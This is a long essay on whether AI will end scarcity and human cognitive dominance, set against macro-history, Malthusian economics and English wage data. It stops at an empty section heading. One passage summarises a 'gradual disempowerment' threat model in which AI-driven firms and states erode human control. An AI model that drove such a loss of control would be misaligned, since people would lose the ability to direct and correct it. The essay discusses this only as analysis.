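# Does artificial intelligence end human scarcity and human cognitive dominance? The view from long-run history

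## What is said to be ending?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work that would otherwise take human thought. Some economists, historians and AI developers expect it to change human life more deeply than any earlier technology. They tend to argue that AI might end the scarcity of resources that people have always lived with, and that it might overtake humans, who have always been the most intelligent beings on Earth. On this view, farming and industry transformed how people lived but changed neither condition.

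The two reasons have separate histories. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, wrote that the struggle for subsistence had so far been "the primary, most pressing problem of the human race". He thought that technical progress and compound interest could solve it within a hundred years, or at least bring a solution within sight, provided there were no important wars and no important rise in population. The statement about intelligence is more recent. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, remarked that for all of recorded history, and for much longer, "humankind has been the most intelligent thing on this planet". He expected that to stop being true within a couple of years, and thought it arguable that it had stopped already. Keynes was not thinking of intelligent machines,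 and Smith's worry is not poverty. Joined together, the claims make this argument:

1. Humans have always lived with scarcity.
2. Humans have always been the most intelligent agents on Earth.
3. These two facts shaped every earlier era.
4. AI will remove both of them.
5. Therefore AI is a break of a kind that farming and industry were not.

Historians and archaeologists can test the statements about the past, but the forecast has to rest mainly on economic models and the record of what AI systems can do. The conclusion would be trivial without the claim that scarcity and human cognitive dominance shaped every era, because the end of a condition is a turning point only if much of human life depended on it. For example, no human being had stood on the Moon until two men did in 1969, and people then went on working, trading and governing much as before. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case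 That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog post on the long-run effects of AI, lists some other assumptions that might stop holding along with these two conditions: that factories can multiply while the supply of labour grows slowly, that a skill takes years to pass on, and that most output goes to meeting people's needs.

### Macro-history and the idea of a break

Claims on this scale belong to macro-history, the study of patterns across many societies and thousands of years. For example, *Macrohistory* (Collins, 1999) describes the theory that revolutions start at the top, when a state runs short of money, rather than from discontent below. Inayatullah, who uses macro-history to study the future, thinks it provides some distance from the many announcements of a new age, and so helps to tell passing disturbances from real transformations.

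A break is a change that ends a condition that held in all earlier eras. Faster change of the same kind is not enough. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Jason Crawford points out that the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age, and he suggests that AI could raise growth to double digits. Such growth would be extraordinary, but by itself it would continue the pattern of accelerating growth. The historian Ian Morris, speaking to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, forecast an upheaval as abrupt as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which likewise makes the coming change the next in a series.

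Second Thoughts makes the stronger claim, placing fully developed AI at 10 on forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", above farming and industry and level only with the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species. The post argues that when earlier machines took over one job, people moved to another that no machine could yet do, but AI may eventually learn the next job faster than people can.

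Whether a change counts as a break depends on which condition it is meant to end. By the bare definition, industry was also a break, because it ended the reliance on muscle power, helped by a little wind, that every earlier era had shared. AI is different, if the argument is right, because it would end scarcity and human intellectual superiority, which industry supposedly left in place.

Under this definition, a break can be gradual. Second Thoughts shows how a small change can cross a threshold with the example of a virus, which dies out if its carriers infect 0.9 other people on average but can sweep through a population if they infect 1.1. Keynes expected the economic problem to end gradually, as more and more people became free of it. Permanence matters more than speed. Keynes allowed for "golden intervals" in the ancient world, and many macro-historians hold that history runs in cycles.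 Inayatullah cites Ibn Khaldun, who thought that a dynasty's unity and creativity drained away over four generations. A century of plenty followed by a return to want would fit such a theory and would not count as a break.

### Three senses of scarcity

Subsistence scarcity means too little food, fuel and shelter for most people to live securely. A household whose grain runs out a month before the harvest suffers from it. Keynes, writing about this kind of scarcity, estimated that the average standard of living in the civilised centres of the world barely changed between about 2000 BC and the start of the eighteenth century, and that the best periods were at most twice as good as the others.

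Economic scarcity is the need to choose between uses of limited means, however rich a society is. Lionel Robbins gave the idea its standard form in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Most English-speaking economists of his day thought their subject was the causes of material welfare. Robbins objected that the theory of wages explains an orchestra player's pay as well as a sewage collector's, although the orchestra's playing has nothing to do with material welfare. He instead defined economics as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". According to Howson's *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (2020), this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

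Robbins named four conditions for scarcity in this sense. People have more than one end, they lack the time and means to achieve them all, they could use the same time and means for different ends, and some ends matter more than others. (He added the last condition in the second edition.) If any of these conditions fails, nobody has to economise. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, but if people could neither trade it nor keep it for later, they had nothing to decide. Air is a free good because taking a breath does not deprive anyone of another. Robbins's everyday example is a person who wants both bread and sleep but has only twenty-four hours in which to earn the bread and get the sleep.

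Keynes and Robbins both wrote of an "economic problem" but meant different things by it. For Keynes it was getting enough to live on, which a sufficiently rich society could solve. Robbins meant having to choose how to use limited means, and even a millionaire has to do that when he has two invitations for his one free evening. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and output but disagree about whether scarcity will end, because one follows Keynes and the other Robbins.

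Positional scarcity concerns goods that only some people can have, whatever total output is. A flat with a view of the park is one example, since building more flats in front of it would spoil the view. The term comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, who never quite defined it in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. The limit may be physical, as with paintings by Old Masters, or social. A status symbol loses its point once everybody owns one, and a beach valued for being undiscovered loses that quality when crowds arrive. Keynes had similarly thought that needs people feel whatever their neighbours have can be satisfied, but that the desire for superiority may be insatiable because it rises with the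 general level.

These senses of scarcity overlap. A positional good is also scarce in Robbins's sense, and a hungry household faces especially hard choices. But ending hunger would not change the competition for the flat.

### Three parts of cognitive dominance

Cognitive dominance is humans' position as the agents best able to solve problems in general and, through that ability, to direct what happens on Earth. Writers on AI often treat the ability and the control as a single thing. Smith's title is about who is smartest, and his subtitle is about who controls humanity's destiny. He connects the two with an animal comparison, saying that people keep rabbits as pets and not tigers because a tiger could kill them, and that from now on everyone will be "sleeping next to a tiger". The comparison also shows why ability and control need separate treatment, since tigers are far stronger than unarmed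 people but do not control the countries they live in.

One part is whether an AI system can out-think an individual person. Most of Smith's evidence concerns this. He cites gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, hard mathematical problems that AI solved on its own, and top grades in graduate courses. He grants that intelligence has no single undisputed measure.

Organised groups can do things that none of their members could do alone, as when a company and its suppliers design and build an airliner. Second Thoughts dates the importance of *Homo sapiens* from when the species could advance through culture instead of genetic change, and culture is the work of groups. A machine that outperforms any one scientist might therefore still not match a laboratory. But AI systems can also work in groups, and some developers already compare AI to groups of people. Crawford cites the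 prediction of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that sufficiently powerful AI would be like a "country of geniuses in a data center".

Control over outcomes means having one's aims prevail, and either control or superior ability can exist without the other. Crawford imagines AI good enough to replace chief executives, with humanity as the board of directors. People would own the economy, set its goals, judge the results and dismiss AI systems that perform badly. In this scenario, humans would lose their lead in ability but keep control.

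*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a machine revolt or a sudden leap in AI ability. In this scenario, firms replace people with AI because it is more competitive. They use their growing economic power to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which makes them richer still. Meanwhile, the mechanisms that kept institutions attentive to people weaken. For instance, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work. AI may also give that state new influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise against the trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one.

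### Why either claim could be true without the other

Either scarcity or human dominance could end without the other, so four outcomes are possible. The table uses "scarcity" in the subsistence sense and "dominance" to mean control.

| | People still direct outcomes | People no longer direct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Most people have plenty | AI does the work and people set the goals, as in Crawford's board of directors | AI systems feed, amuse and manage people who decide nothing of importance, as in the film *WALL-E* |
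| Most people stay poor | AI adds little to output, or a small group of people keeps the gains | AI systems run the economy and people can no longer command resources, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe |

The two claims are related, because the same technical advances would drive both changes and whoever controls AI would have a large say in who gets what it produces. But neither claim implies the other. An argument that AI will make the world rich does not show that humans will lose control of it, nor would proof that AI can out-think everyone show that scarcity will end.

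### What would count as evidence

Predicted dates are a poor test of these claims. Smith writes of a couple of years and Second Thoughts of up to fifty, so a forecast that misses its date may only have been early. What would count as better evidence depends on which sense of scarcity, or which part of dominance, a claim is about.

Subsistence scarcity would have ended if nearly everyone had secure food, fuel and shelter that lasted through bad harvests, wars and population growth. A steep rise in world output would not be enough to show this, since average output can rise while the poor become no better off.

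The end of economic scarcity is harder to establish, because falling prices are weak evidence of it. Robbins's free goods are those people can use without giving up any alternative, so the evidence would have to be that nobody needs to price, ration or queue for important goods such as land and energy. As long as the operator of a data centre must decide whose job runs first, AI is scarce in Robbins's sense. Scarcity depends on wants as much as on means. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, distinguishes a passing shortage, such as one caused by drought, from a permanent scarcity in which wants stay ahead of productivity. He also reports the philosopher David Gauthier's view that a world without scarcity is unthinkable, because people find fulfilment in overcoming obstacles. If Gauthier is right, no fact about AI could show that economic scarcity had ended.

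According to Tyssedal's summary of Hirsch, when too many people want a positional good, it can become crowded, its price can rise as at an auction, or candidates can face more requirements, such as more years of education for the same job. If all three effects eased as output grew, that would be evidence that AI was ending positional scarcity. It would be evidence against this if people who had everything else spent more and more on competing for such goods.

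For individual ability, the claim that human cognitive dominance is ending requires AI systems that match or beat the best people at nearly all mental work, including unfamiliar tasks and matters of judgement. A chess program that defeats every grandmaster doesn't demonstrate general problem-solving ability. A lasting set of tasks at which people stayed ahead would be evidence against the claim. For groups, the fair comparison is between AI systems working unaided and whole laboratories, firms or ministries, on projects that take months or years. If teams of people and AI continue to outperform AI alone, people are still contributing something.

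The past can also supply counter-evidence. Claassen notes that some anthropologists think hunter-gatherers, who wanted little and worked little, hardly knew scarcity. Morris observes that bigger-brained species of early humans repeatedly replaced one another, so how long "humans" have been the most intelligent agents depends on which species count as human.

Control is the most difficult to observe, because people could keep every formal power and still, in Crawford's phrase, be "just along for the ride". A minister's signature on a plan that an AI system drafted shows very little about who is in control. It would be stronger evidence of human control if ministers, owners or voters rejected such plans, accepted the consequences and got their way. If they tried repeatedly and failed, that would be evidence of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, even if no one could say exactly when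 it happened.

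## How do macro-historians divide the past into eras?

Historians have to choose a criterion for dividing the past into eras, because diet, weapons, beliefs and cities did not all change at the same time. Ian Morris uses energy, David Christian uses complexity, and Yuval Noah Harari uses how people think and cooperate. All three treat the start of farming as a boundary, but they place AI very differently, mostly because they use different criteria.

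### Energy, complexity and shared stories

Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that people have found three main ways to get energy: foraging for wild plants and animals, farming, and burning fossil fuels. He measures energy capture, which is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings per person per day, as food, fuel and materials. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, puts it at 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories in the simplest tropical hunter-gatherer societies, just over 30,000 in the richest farming empires, and 230,000 in the United States in 2000. Most of this growth has come from energy that people do not eat, since an adult needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day and cannot healthily eat much more than 3,000.

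In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that energy sets the benefits and drawbacks of people's choices but does not dictate what a society is like. Foragers have to keep moving and tend to treat one another as equals. Farming societies needed roads, ports and irrigation, and those that organised this work from the top down generally outcompeted the others. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) reports that Morris thinks tolerance of hierarchy tends to rise with farming and fall with fossil fuels, while tolerance of violence between people falls throughout.

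AI has no obvious place in this scheme, because it uses energy rather than supplying it. In the Stanford News interview *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says*, Morris described the twenty-first century as a race between stagnation and turning the fossil-fuel economy into something entirely new. By his own measure, the next era would begin with a new way of getting energy. He discusses intelligent machines in terms of biological evolution instead. He told Stanford News that technology might produce "post-humans" as far from us as we are from Neanderthals. By 2023 he doubted that machines would want to merge with people, and he told 80,000 Hours that we might understand them about as well as his horses understand him.

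Christian, who helped found the field of big history, begins with the Big Bang. His *Maps of Time* (2004) and *Origin Story* (2018) describe thresholds at which something appeared that was more complex than anything before it. He usually lists eight: the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the solar system, life, human collective learning, farming, and the modern world of fossil fuels. Collective learning means sharing knowledge in enough detail that it builds up across generations. Because complexity is hard to measure, Christian uses the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's estimates of how much energy flows through each gram of a thing every second. These are about 2 ergs for the Sun, 20,000 for a human body and 500,000 for modern human society.

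AI is not among the eight thresholds. *Origin Story* mentions a possible ninth, but Christian associates it with a sustainable world order, not with machines. Still, if collective learning set humans apart, machines that added to the store of knowledge without human help would change the process he thinks has driven human history.

Harari's *Sapiens* (2014 in English) divides history by three revolutions and uses no numerical measure. The cognitive revolution came about 70,000 years ago, the agricultural revolution came about 12,000 years ago, and the scientific revolution began about 500 years ago. In the cognitive revolution, people became able to talk about things that exist only in shared imagination, such as gods and nations, which allowed large numbers of strangers to cooperate. Harari traces the scientific revolution to a new willingness to admit ignorance, and he treats industry as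 one of its later results. His first date is open to dispute. The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that signs of modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa, starting long before 70,000 years ago.

Of the three, Harari gives AI the largest role. *Sapiens* ends with engineered bodies, cyborgs and inorganic life replacing natural selection, and in *Nexus* (2024) he calls AI the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. If human power rests on shared stories, it matters a great deal that AI can now write them. A historian of energy might see AI as just another use of electricity.

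### Morris's index of social development

Only Morris has scored societies at regular intervals since the last ice age, which makes his scheme the easiest of the three to check. He defines social development as a group's "ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". He says modern Japan scores higher than medieval Japan, but that this implies nothing about whether its people are happier or better.

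The index compares the West, meaning the societies that grew out of the first farming communities in south-west Asia, with the East, meaning those that grew out of the first farming communities between China's Yellow and Yangzi rivers. Morris scores only the most developed part of each region at any date. The Western score is therefore for Mesopotamia in 4000 BCE, the central Mediterranean in 100 CE and the United States in 2000.

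He scores four traits:

- energy capture;
- organisation, for which the size of the largest city stands in;
- war-making capacity, the force that a society can bring to bear in war;
- information technology, which combines how many people can read and calculate with how powerful their tools are for storing and sending information.

For each trait, Morris gives 250 points to the region with the highest level in 2000 and scales every other score in proportion. Americans captured 230,000 kilocalories, so the West gets 250 points and each point represents 920 kilocalories. Japan's 104,000 kilocalories give the East 113 points. For information technology, Morris multiplies a score for people's skills by a score for their technology. In 2000 the East scored 100 for skills and 1.89 for technology, which makes 189 points. In 1900 it scored 30 for skills but only 0.01 for technology, because Japanese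 technology was still largely pre-electrical, which makes 0.3 points. He weights the four traits equally because, like the anthropologist Raoul Naroll before him, he saw no good reason to favour any of them.

| Date | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| 5000 BCE | 8.76 | 7.08 |
| 1000 BCE | 22.30 | 18.89 |
| 100 CE | 43.30 | 33.44 |
| 700 CE | 28.47 | 38.91 |
| 1100 CE | 30.76 | 42.17 |
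| 1800 CE | 50.63 | 49.78 |
| 1900 CE | 170.24 | 71.09 |
| 2000 CE | 906.37 | 564.83 |

These scores contain one sharp upward bend, after 1800. The Western score more than tripled in the nineteenth century and multiplied more than fivefold in the twentieth. The arrival of farming is hard to see at all, since the Western score took 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BCE. Farming begins a new era for Morris because people got their energy in a new way, and not because the index jumps there. (The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, draws his boundaries from growth rates.)

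### The year 2103

Morris also extended the two lines into the future. In The Daily Beast's *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (2013), he assumed that both scores would rise in the twenty-first century "just at the same speed" as in the twentieth. The East would then catch up with the West in 2103, at about 5,000 points, though he thought this highly unlikely. Ten years later he told 80,000 Hours that he had projected the lines "linearly", which sounds as if he had added the same number of points each century.

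He can't have done that. Between 1900 and 2000 the West gained 736 points and the East gained 494. If both made the same gains again, the West would have 1,643 points in 2100 and the East 1,059. Neither would be near 5,000, and the East would be further behind than in 2000.

Constant percentage growth comes much closer. The Western score multiplied by 5.32 over the twentieth century, or about 1.7% a year, and the Eastern score by 7.95, or about 2.1% a year. Repeating those multiples gives about 4,830 and 4,490 points in 2100. The number of years from 2000 until the scores meet is

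100 × ln(906.37 ÷ 564.83) ÷ ln(7.945 ÷ 5.324) ≈ 118,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lines therefore cross in about 2118, at roughly 6,500 points, which is near Morris's result but is not the same.

An extra step produces Morris's date exactly. If both scores multiply as before to 2100 and again to 2200, and straight lines join each score's values at those two dates on an ordinary graph, the lines cross in 2103, at about 5,500 points. This is only a reconstruction, but it would explain the word "linearly". It also suits an index that has one score per century but from which Morris dates earlier crossings to single years, 541 and 1773. The word may instead refer to graphs whose vertical axis goes up in tenfold steps, which he often uses and on which constant percentage growth makes a straight line.

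His other remarks also point to percentage growth. He told The Daily Beast that the East was rising almost 50% faster than the West. That is true of the multiples, since 7.95 is 49% more than 5.32, but in points the East had risen more slowly.

The meeting date depends heavily on choices of this kind, as other calculations from the same table of scores show.

| What repeats after 2000 | West in 2100 | East in 2100 | When the scores meet |
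|---|---|---|---|
| The gain in points | 1,643 | 1,059 | Never |
| The growth rate of the total | 4,830 | 4,490 | About 2118 |
| The growth rate of the total, with straight lines between centuries | 4,830 | 4,490 | 2103 |
| The growth rate of each trait separately | 33,000 | 123,000 | About 2036 |
| The growth rate of energy capture, counted alone | 623 | 241 | Never |

Projecting each trait separately gives a date more than sixty years earlier, mainly because the East's information technology score grew 630-fold, from 0.3 to 189. That growth figure depends on the multiplier for pre-electrical technology in 1900, which Morris judged should be 0.01. If he had chosen 0.02, the growth figure would have been half as large.

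Morris was more struck by how high the lines went than by where they crossed. He told 80,000 Hours that a rise to 5,000 points would mean four times as much change in a century as in the whole period since the ice age. (He told Wiblin and Harris nine times, but a gain of about 4,000 points is between four and five times the 900 gained so far.) This comparison counts points, but the projection relies on multiples. The Western score grew about 200-fold between 14,000 BCE and 2000, and is projected to grow only about fivefold by 2100. Morris assumed that it would grow by the same multiple as in the twentieth century, so the projection cannot be evidence of a break.

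### Extinction, transformation or more of the same

In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), Morris considered three futures: humanity might die out, turn into something far more powerful, or go on living much as it does now with better gadgets. He told 80,000 Hours that extinction is nearly certain eventually, because almost every species that has ever existed has died out, so the useful question is when and how it will happen. He considers nuclear war the greatest threat, since the world still has enough warheads to "fight World War II in a single day" even after a 90% cut since the 1980s. But he is fairly optimistic that people will avoid a sudden end, and in that case he expects transformation. That may also count as extinction, because a species that turns into something else has, in a sense, died out.

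Morris rejects the third future outright. One reason is that very large growth must also change how people live. His interviewer noted that growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about thirty times larger in a century. Morris replied that ice-age foragers could not have increased their output thirtyfold and remained foragers. They would have had to settle in villages, work in fields, catch new diseases and obey chiefs. He also thinks the world has too little of the resources people now use for today's economy to grow thirtyfold.

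Another reason is that people tend to put their own society into the futures they imagine. Morris's example is the original *Star Trek*, where a middle-aged white man commands the starship and a black woman answers the calls, as they might have done in a Los Angeles television studio in the 1960s. The Long Now Foundation (2011) reports a talk in which he said that books about the future nearly always make it look like the present, and that this "won't happen".

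The argument about foragers works only if growth continues. If it stopped, people might go on living much as they do now. Morris thinks an economy that runs on fossil fuels cannot stand still, because those fuels are finite and are heating the planet. But by Morris's own account, farming empires pressed against their energy ceiling for nearly 2,000 years without breaking through it, and their people neither died out nor became a new kind of being. He does allow for something similar in other interviews. He warned in The Daily Beast that the world might enter a new dark age before it reached 5,000 points, which is not one of the three futures.

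### How far the index depends on its traits

How much each of the four traits contributes to the index changes over time. Bayesian Investor Blog (2015) points out that, on the simplest way of scaling them, information technology and war-making hardly register until about 1900. They supplied less than one of the West's 50.63 points in 1800, but two-thirds of its gain in the twentieth century. For most of history the index therefore measures energy, with a little city size added, and after 1900 it mainly measures weapons and computers.

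Morris replies that the choice makes little difference to the overall pattern. An index of energy alone would still put the East ahead from about 550 to 1750 CE, and modern scores would still be far higher than ancient ones. He keeps the other traits because energy per person only about doubled in the twentieth century, while war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. His reply is a good defence of the index as a record of the past, but it gives much less support to a forecast, because the traits change at similar rates until about 1900 and at very different rates in the twentieth century, the period from which he projects.

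Morris also found that his pattern of Eastern and Western leads survives if his scores are typically within 10% of what other researchers would calculate, but fails if they are off by 20%. He argues that errors of 20% are impossible because they lead to absurd results. Raising every Western score and lowering every Eastern score by that much would put ancient Rome only five points behind industrial Japan in 1900. This argument assumes that historians already know roughly how developed Rome was. Errors of this size could change the comparison between East and West, but the leap in scores after 1800 is too large for any plausible error to remove.

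### Declines within eras

The index contains some long falls that a list of eras can hide. The Western score dropped by a third between 100 and 700 CE, from 43.30 to 28.47, and did not pass its Roman peak again until the eighteenth century. The East's score fell by about 15% between 1200 and 1400. Bayesian Investor Blog describes the Western crash as worse than any the East is known to have suffered, and suggests that the East may have followed a more cautious strategy.

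Morris finds the same five forces in every great collapse: uncontrolled migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change. He told Stanford News that the Roman Empire, Han China and Song China had developed about as far as a purely agricultural society could, and that they stagnated and broke down because none managed an industrial revolution. This explanation reconciles the declines with the scheme by placing them at the upper limit of an era. It also means that reaching such a limit does not guarantee a new era. Rome reached the limit and declined some seventeen centuries before British manufacturers learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

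### Sungir, Göbekli Tepe and the case against stages

Some archaeological finds seem to belong to a later stage than their dates suggest. About 32,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Sungir, about 150 miles north-east of Moscow, buried their dead in costumes sewn with thousands of small beads, alongside mammoth tusks that they had somehow straightened into long rods. The work took many hundreds of hours. Morris told 80,000 Hours that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, anyone would take them for those of a great chief and his family. He called such cases a real challenge for evolutionary theories of society.

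At Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey, from about 9500 BCE, people without domesticated crops or animals carved stone pillars up to five and a half metres tall and set them in rings. The site lies in what Morris treats as the Western core at that date, yet his score for Western organisation in 9000 BCE is 0.00, because he measures organisation by settlement size and there were no large settlements. Bringing together enough workers to move the pillars took a kind of organisation that the index does not measure. The site is easier to reconcile with the wider scheme, since farming began in the same region soon afterwards and the builders may have been well on the way to a settled life.

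The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow use such finds in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) as part of a broader argument against dividing history into stages. They deny that societies pass from small equal bands to farming villages and then to cities with kings. They argue that many peoples moved back and forth between political systems, sometimes within a single year. On the North American plains, for example, some nations appointed police with real powers of punishment for the great bison hunt and disbanded them afterwards. On this view, Sungir and Göbekli Tepe may reflect seasonal gatherings with their own temporary rules. Graeber and Wengrow also cite very large settlements in Ukraine from around 4000 BCE that had no palaces or other clear signs of rulers. And they note that people in the Middle East grew crops for some 3,000 years before they depended on them,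 a slower change than the term "Agricultural Revolution" suggests.

The historian Walter Scheidel replied in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022) that Graeber and Wengrow pay too little attention to material conditions, and so cannot explain why most of the world still ended up with farming and hierarchical states. Morris could make a similar reply, because his scheme describes which arrangements won out and does not claim that people never tried others. He told Wiblin and Harris that forager societies are "overwhelmingly" egalitarian but "not 100%". If he is right, a few grand burials are weak evidence against his scheme.

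Graeber and Wengrow's evidence is stronger against the idea that each way of getting food comes with one kind of society than against the limits on energy. None of their examples shows foragers capturing as much energy as Romans, or Romans as much as people who burn coal. Exceptions don't necessarily refute an era scheme, because it describes what was usual, but a single well-documented exception would refute a claim that some condition has held through all of human history.

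## Has scarcity always governed human life?

A society in which most people lived securely for generations would be an exception to subsistence scarcity. Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that when people produce more, their numbers grow, and the extra people use up the gain. Many economists think that, for this reason, no such society could have lasted before about 1800.

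### How a Malthusian economy works

A Malthusian economy is one in which gains in output lead to more people, and income per person returns to near subsistence. A simple version has one equation for income:

y = A(X/N)^a

Here y is income per person, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and N is the population. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding lowers income. If a is 0.5, doubling the number of people on the same land cuts each person's income by 29%, because everyone has less land to work with.

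Population responds to income, y. When y is high, people marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of their children die, while births fall and deaths rise when y is low. At some income in between, y*, births equal deaths and the population stays the same size.

Suppose a is 0.5, the economy starts at y*, and income, technology, land and population all equal 1. Farmers then adopt a better plough and better seed, which double A. Income per person doubles at once, which puts it above y*, so the population starts to grow.

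| Stage | Population | Income per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Population has tripled | 3 | 1.15 | 3.46 |
| Births equal deaths again | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The population stops growing only when it has quadrupled and income per person has returned to its old level. In general, the population settles at X(A/y*)^(1/a). Technology affects how many people the land supports but not y*, so it doesn't change how well they live in the long run. If a plague kills half the population, the survivors' income rises by 41%, then falls back over later generations as the population recovers.

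The income y* depends on whatever affects births and deaths apart from income. A custom of late marriage raises it, because people must then be better off before they have enough children to replace themselves. Dirty towns and frequent wars also raise it, by killing people who would otherwise have competed for land. A society can therefore be fully Malthusian and still feed most of its people tolerably well.

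### Crowded or rich?

If the model is right, the most technologically advanced societies before industrialization should have been densely populated but not especially rich. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because more people may produce more inventions, they needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population. They used the time since most people within a country's present borders had taken up farming, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. As a further check, they predicted that date from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in the region.

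Among 147 countries in 1500, those that had farmed for 1% longer had population densities 1.09% higher on average, after adjusting for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. Income estimates exist for only 31 of these countries. Among those 31, farming for 1% longer was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income, and the income difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On these estimates, a country that had farmed for twice as long would have been about two and a half times as densely populated and about 12% richer.

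With so few countries, the test cannot rule out a moderate effect on income. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.16 runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. The data are also weak. The population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, which includes many estimates that are little more than guesses. The income figures are Angus Maddison's, and if he had filled gaps by assuming that incomes stagnated, the test would be partly circular. To reduce this risk, Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, which changed the estimate for 1500 only slightly, to 0.17. The contrast between population and income is clearest for land quality. Land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% more people and just 0.04% more income.

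### Six centuries of English wages

England has unusually long records of wages and population, so historians can follow the same economy through a plague and the recovery that followed. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, collected building workers' wages and found no trend in what those wages could buy before 1800.

The population roughly halved between 1300 and 1450, a period of repeated plagues that included the Black Death of 1348. Real wages were 161% higher in 1440 than in 1270, a bigger swing than Keynes had allowed for. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

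Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this fall and recovery in population to date the start of English productivity growth. If technology had improved between 1300 and 1630, the same number of people on the same land should have earned more in 1630. To measure how much crowding reduced wages, they compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused most of the change in both. This gave a value of 0.70 for *a*, which implies that doubling technology would eventually multiply the population by about 2.7, not four. They could then estimate the level of technology in each decade from wages and population.

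In their fuller model, which includes capital and lets land become less important after 1760, productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590. It grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Clark had earlier put the break at around 1640 by comparing wages with population. Both estimates put the start of growth well before the classic Industrial Revolution, though 2% a decade is very slow by modern standards.

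Other historians think that English living standards had been rising for much longer. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270. Clark and McComb, in *Before the Dawn*, reply that medieval workers lived about as well as those of 1800, citing the food employers gave workers, how much meat and dairy people ate, their height and the quality of their housing. Some of the disagreement may come from the length of the working year. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death and many more by the eighteenth century. A family could then earn more each year at the same daily wage, but it would have less free time.

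In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen divides a labourer's yearly earnings by the cost of keeping a family at bare subsistence. In the eighteenth century, labourers in London and Amsterdam earned about four times that cost, while those in Florence earned little more than the minimum. These figures are consistent with most people being poor, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that every working family before industrialization lived at the edge of hunger.

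The English evidence is weaker for the other half of the model, in which higher income speeds up population growth. In their main estimate, Bouscasse and colleagues find that doubling real income raised population growth by only about 2 or 3 percentage points a decade, and they cannot rule out zero. When they allow for changes in days worked, the effect is about 6 points and clearly positive. The population would have taken 116 years to recover half its losses from a plague on this larger estimate, and 354 years on the main one. Wages could therefore take generations to return to their old level after the Black Death.

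This slowness helps explain the long periods of prosperity before 1800 that critics often cite against Malthus, in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic. If technology keeps improving, population has to keep catching up, so income settles above its old level for as long as the improvement lasts. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that steady productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double real wages, and 6% would quadruple them. Once the improvement stopped, wages would drift down again over centuries.

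### An economy that ran on plants

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historical demographer E. A. Wrigley explained why earlier economies depended so heavily on land. He called them "organic" because they got almost everything they used from plants or from animals that ate plants. Grain fed people, oats and hay fed horses, wood heated homes and smelted iron, and wool came from sheep on pasture. All of this depended on sunlight captured by photosynthesis, and the plants on a given area of land can capture only so much in a year.

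Land used to grow grain could not also grow fodder or wood. Keeping more horses therefore meant less bread or firewood, and a larger iron industry needed more woodland for charcoal. Better farming could raise yields, but these uses still competed for land. This competition is a physical reason for the limit on energy capture that Morris thinks farming empires reached.

Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show how closely energy was tied to land. In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88% of energy. Wind and water supplied just over 1%. Most of the rest was coal, which formed from plants that grew hundreds of millions of years ago and so used almost no farmland or forest. Coal supplied half of English energy by 1700 and 92% by 1850, when it gave nearly eighty times as much energy as all the firewood burned in 1560. England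 had begun to loosen land's limit on energy before steam engines were common, though most of the world had not.

### Sahlins and the affluent foragers

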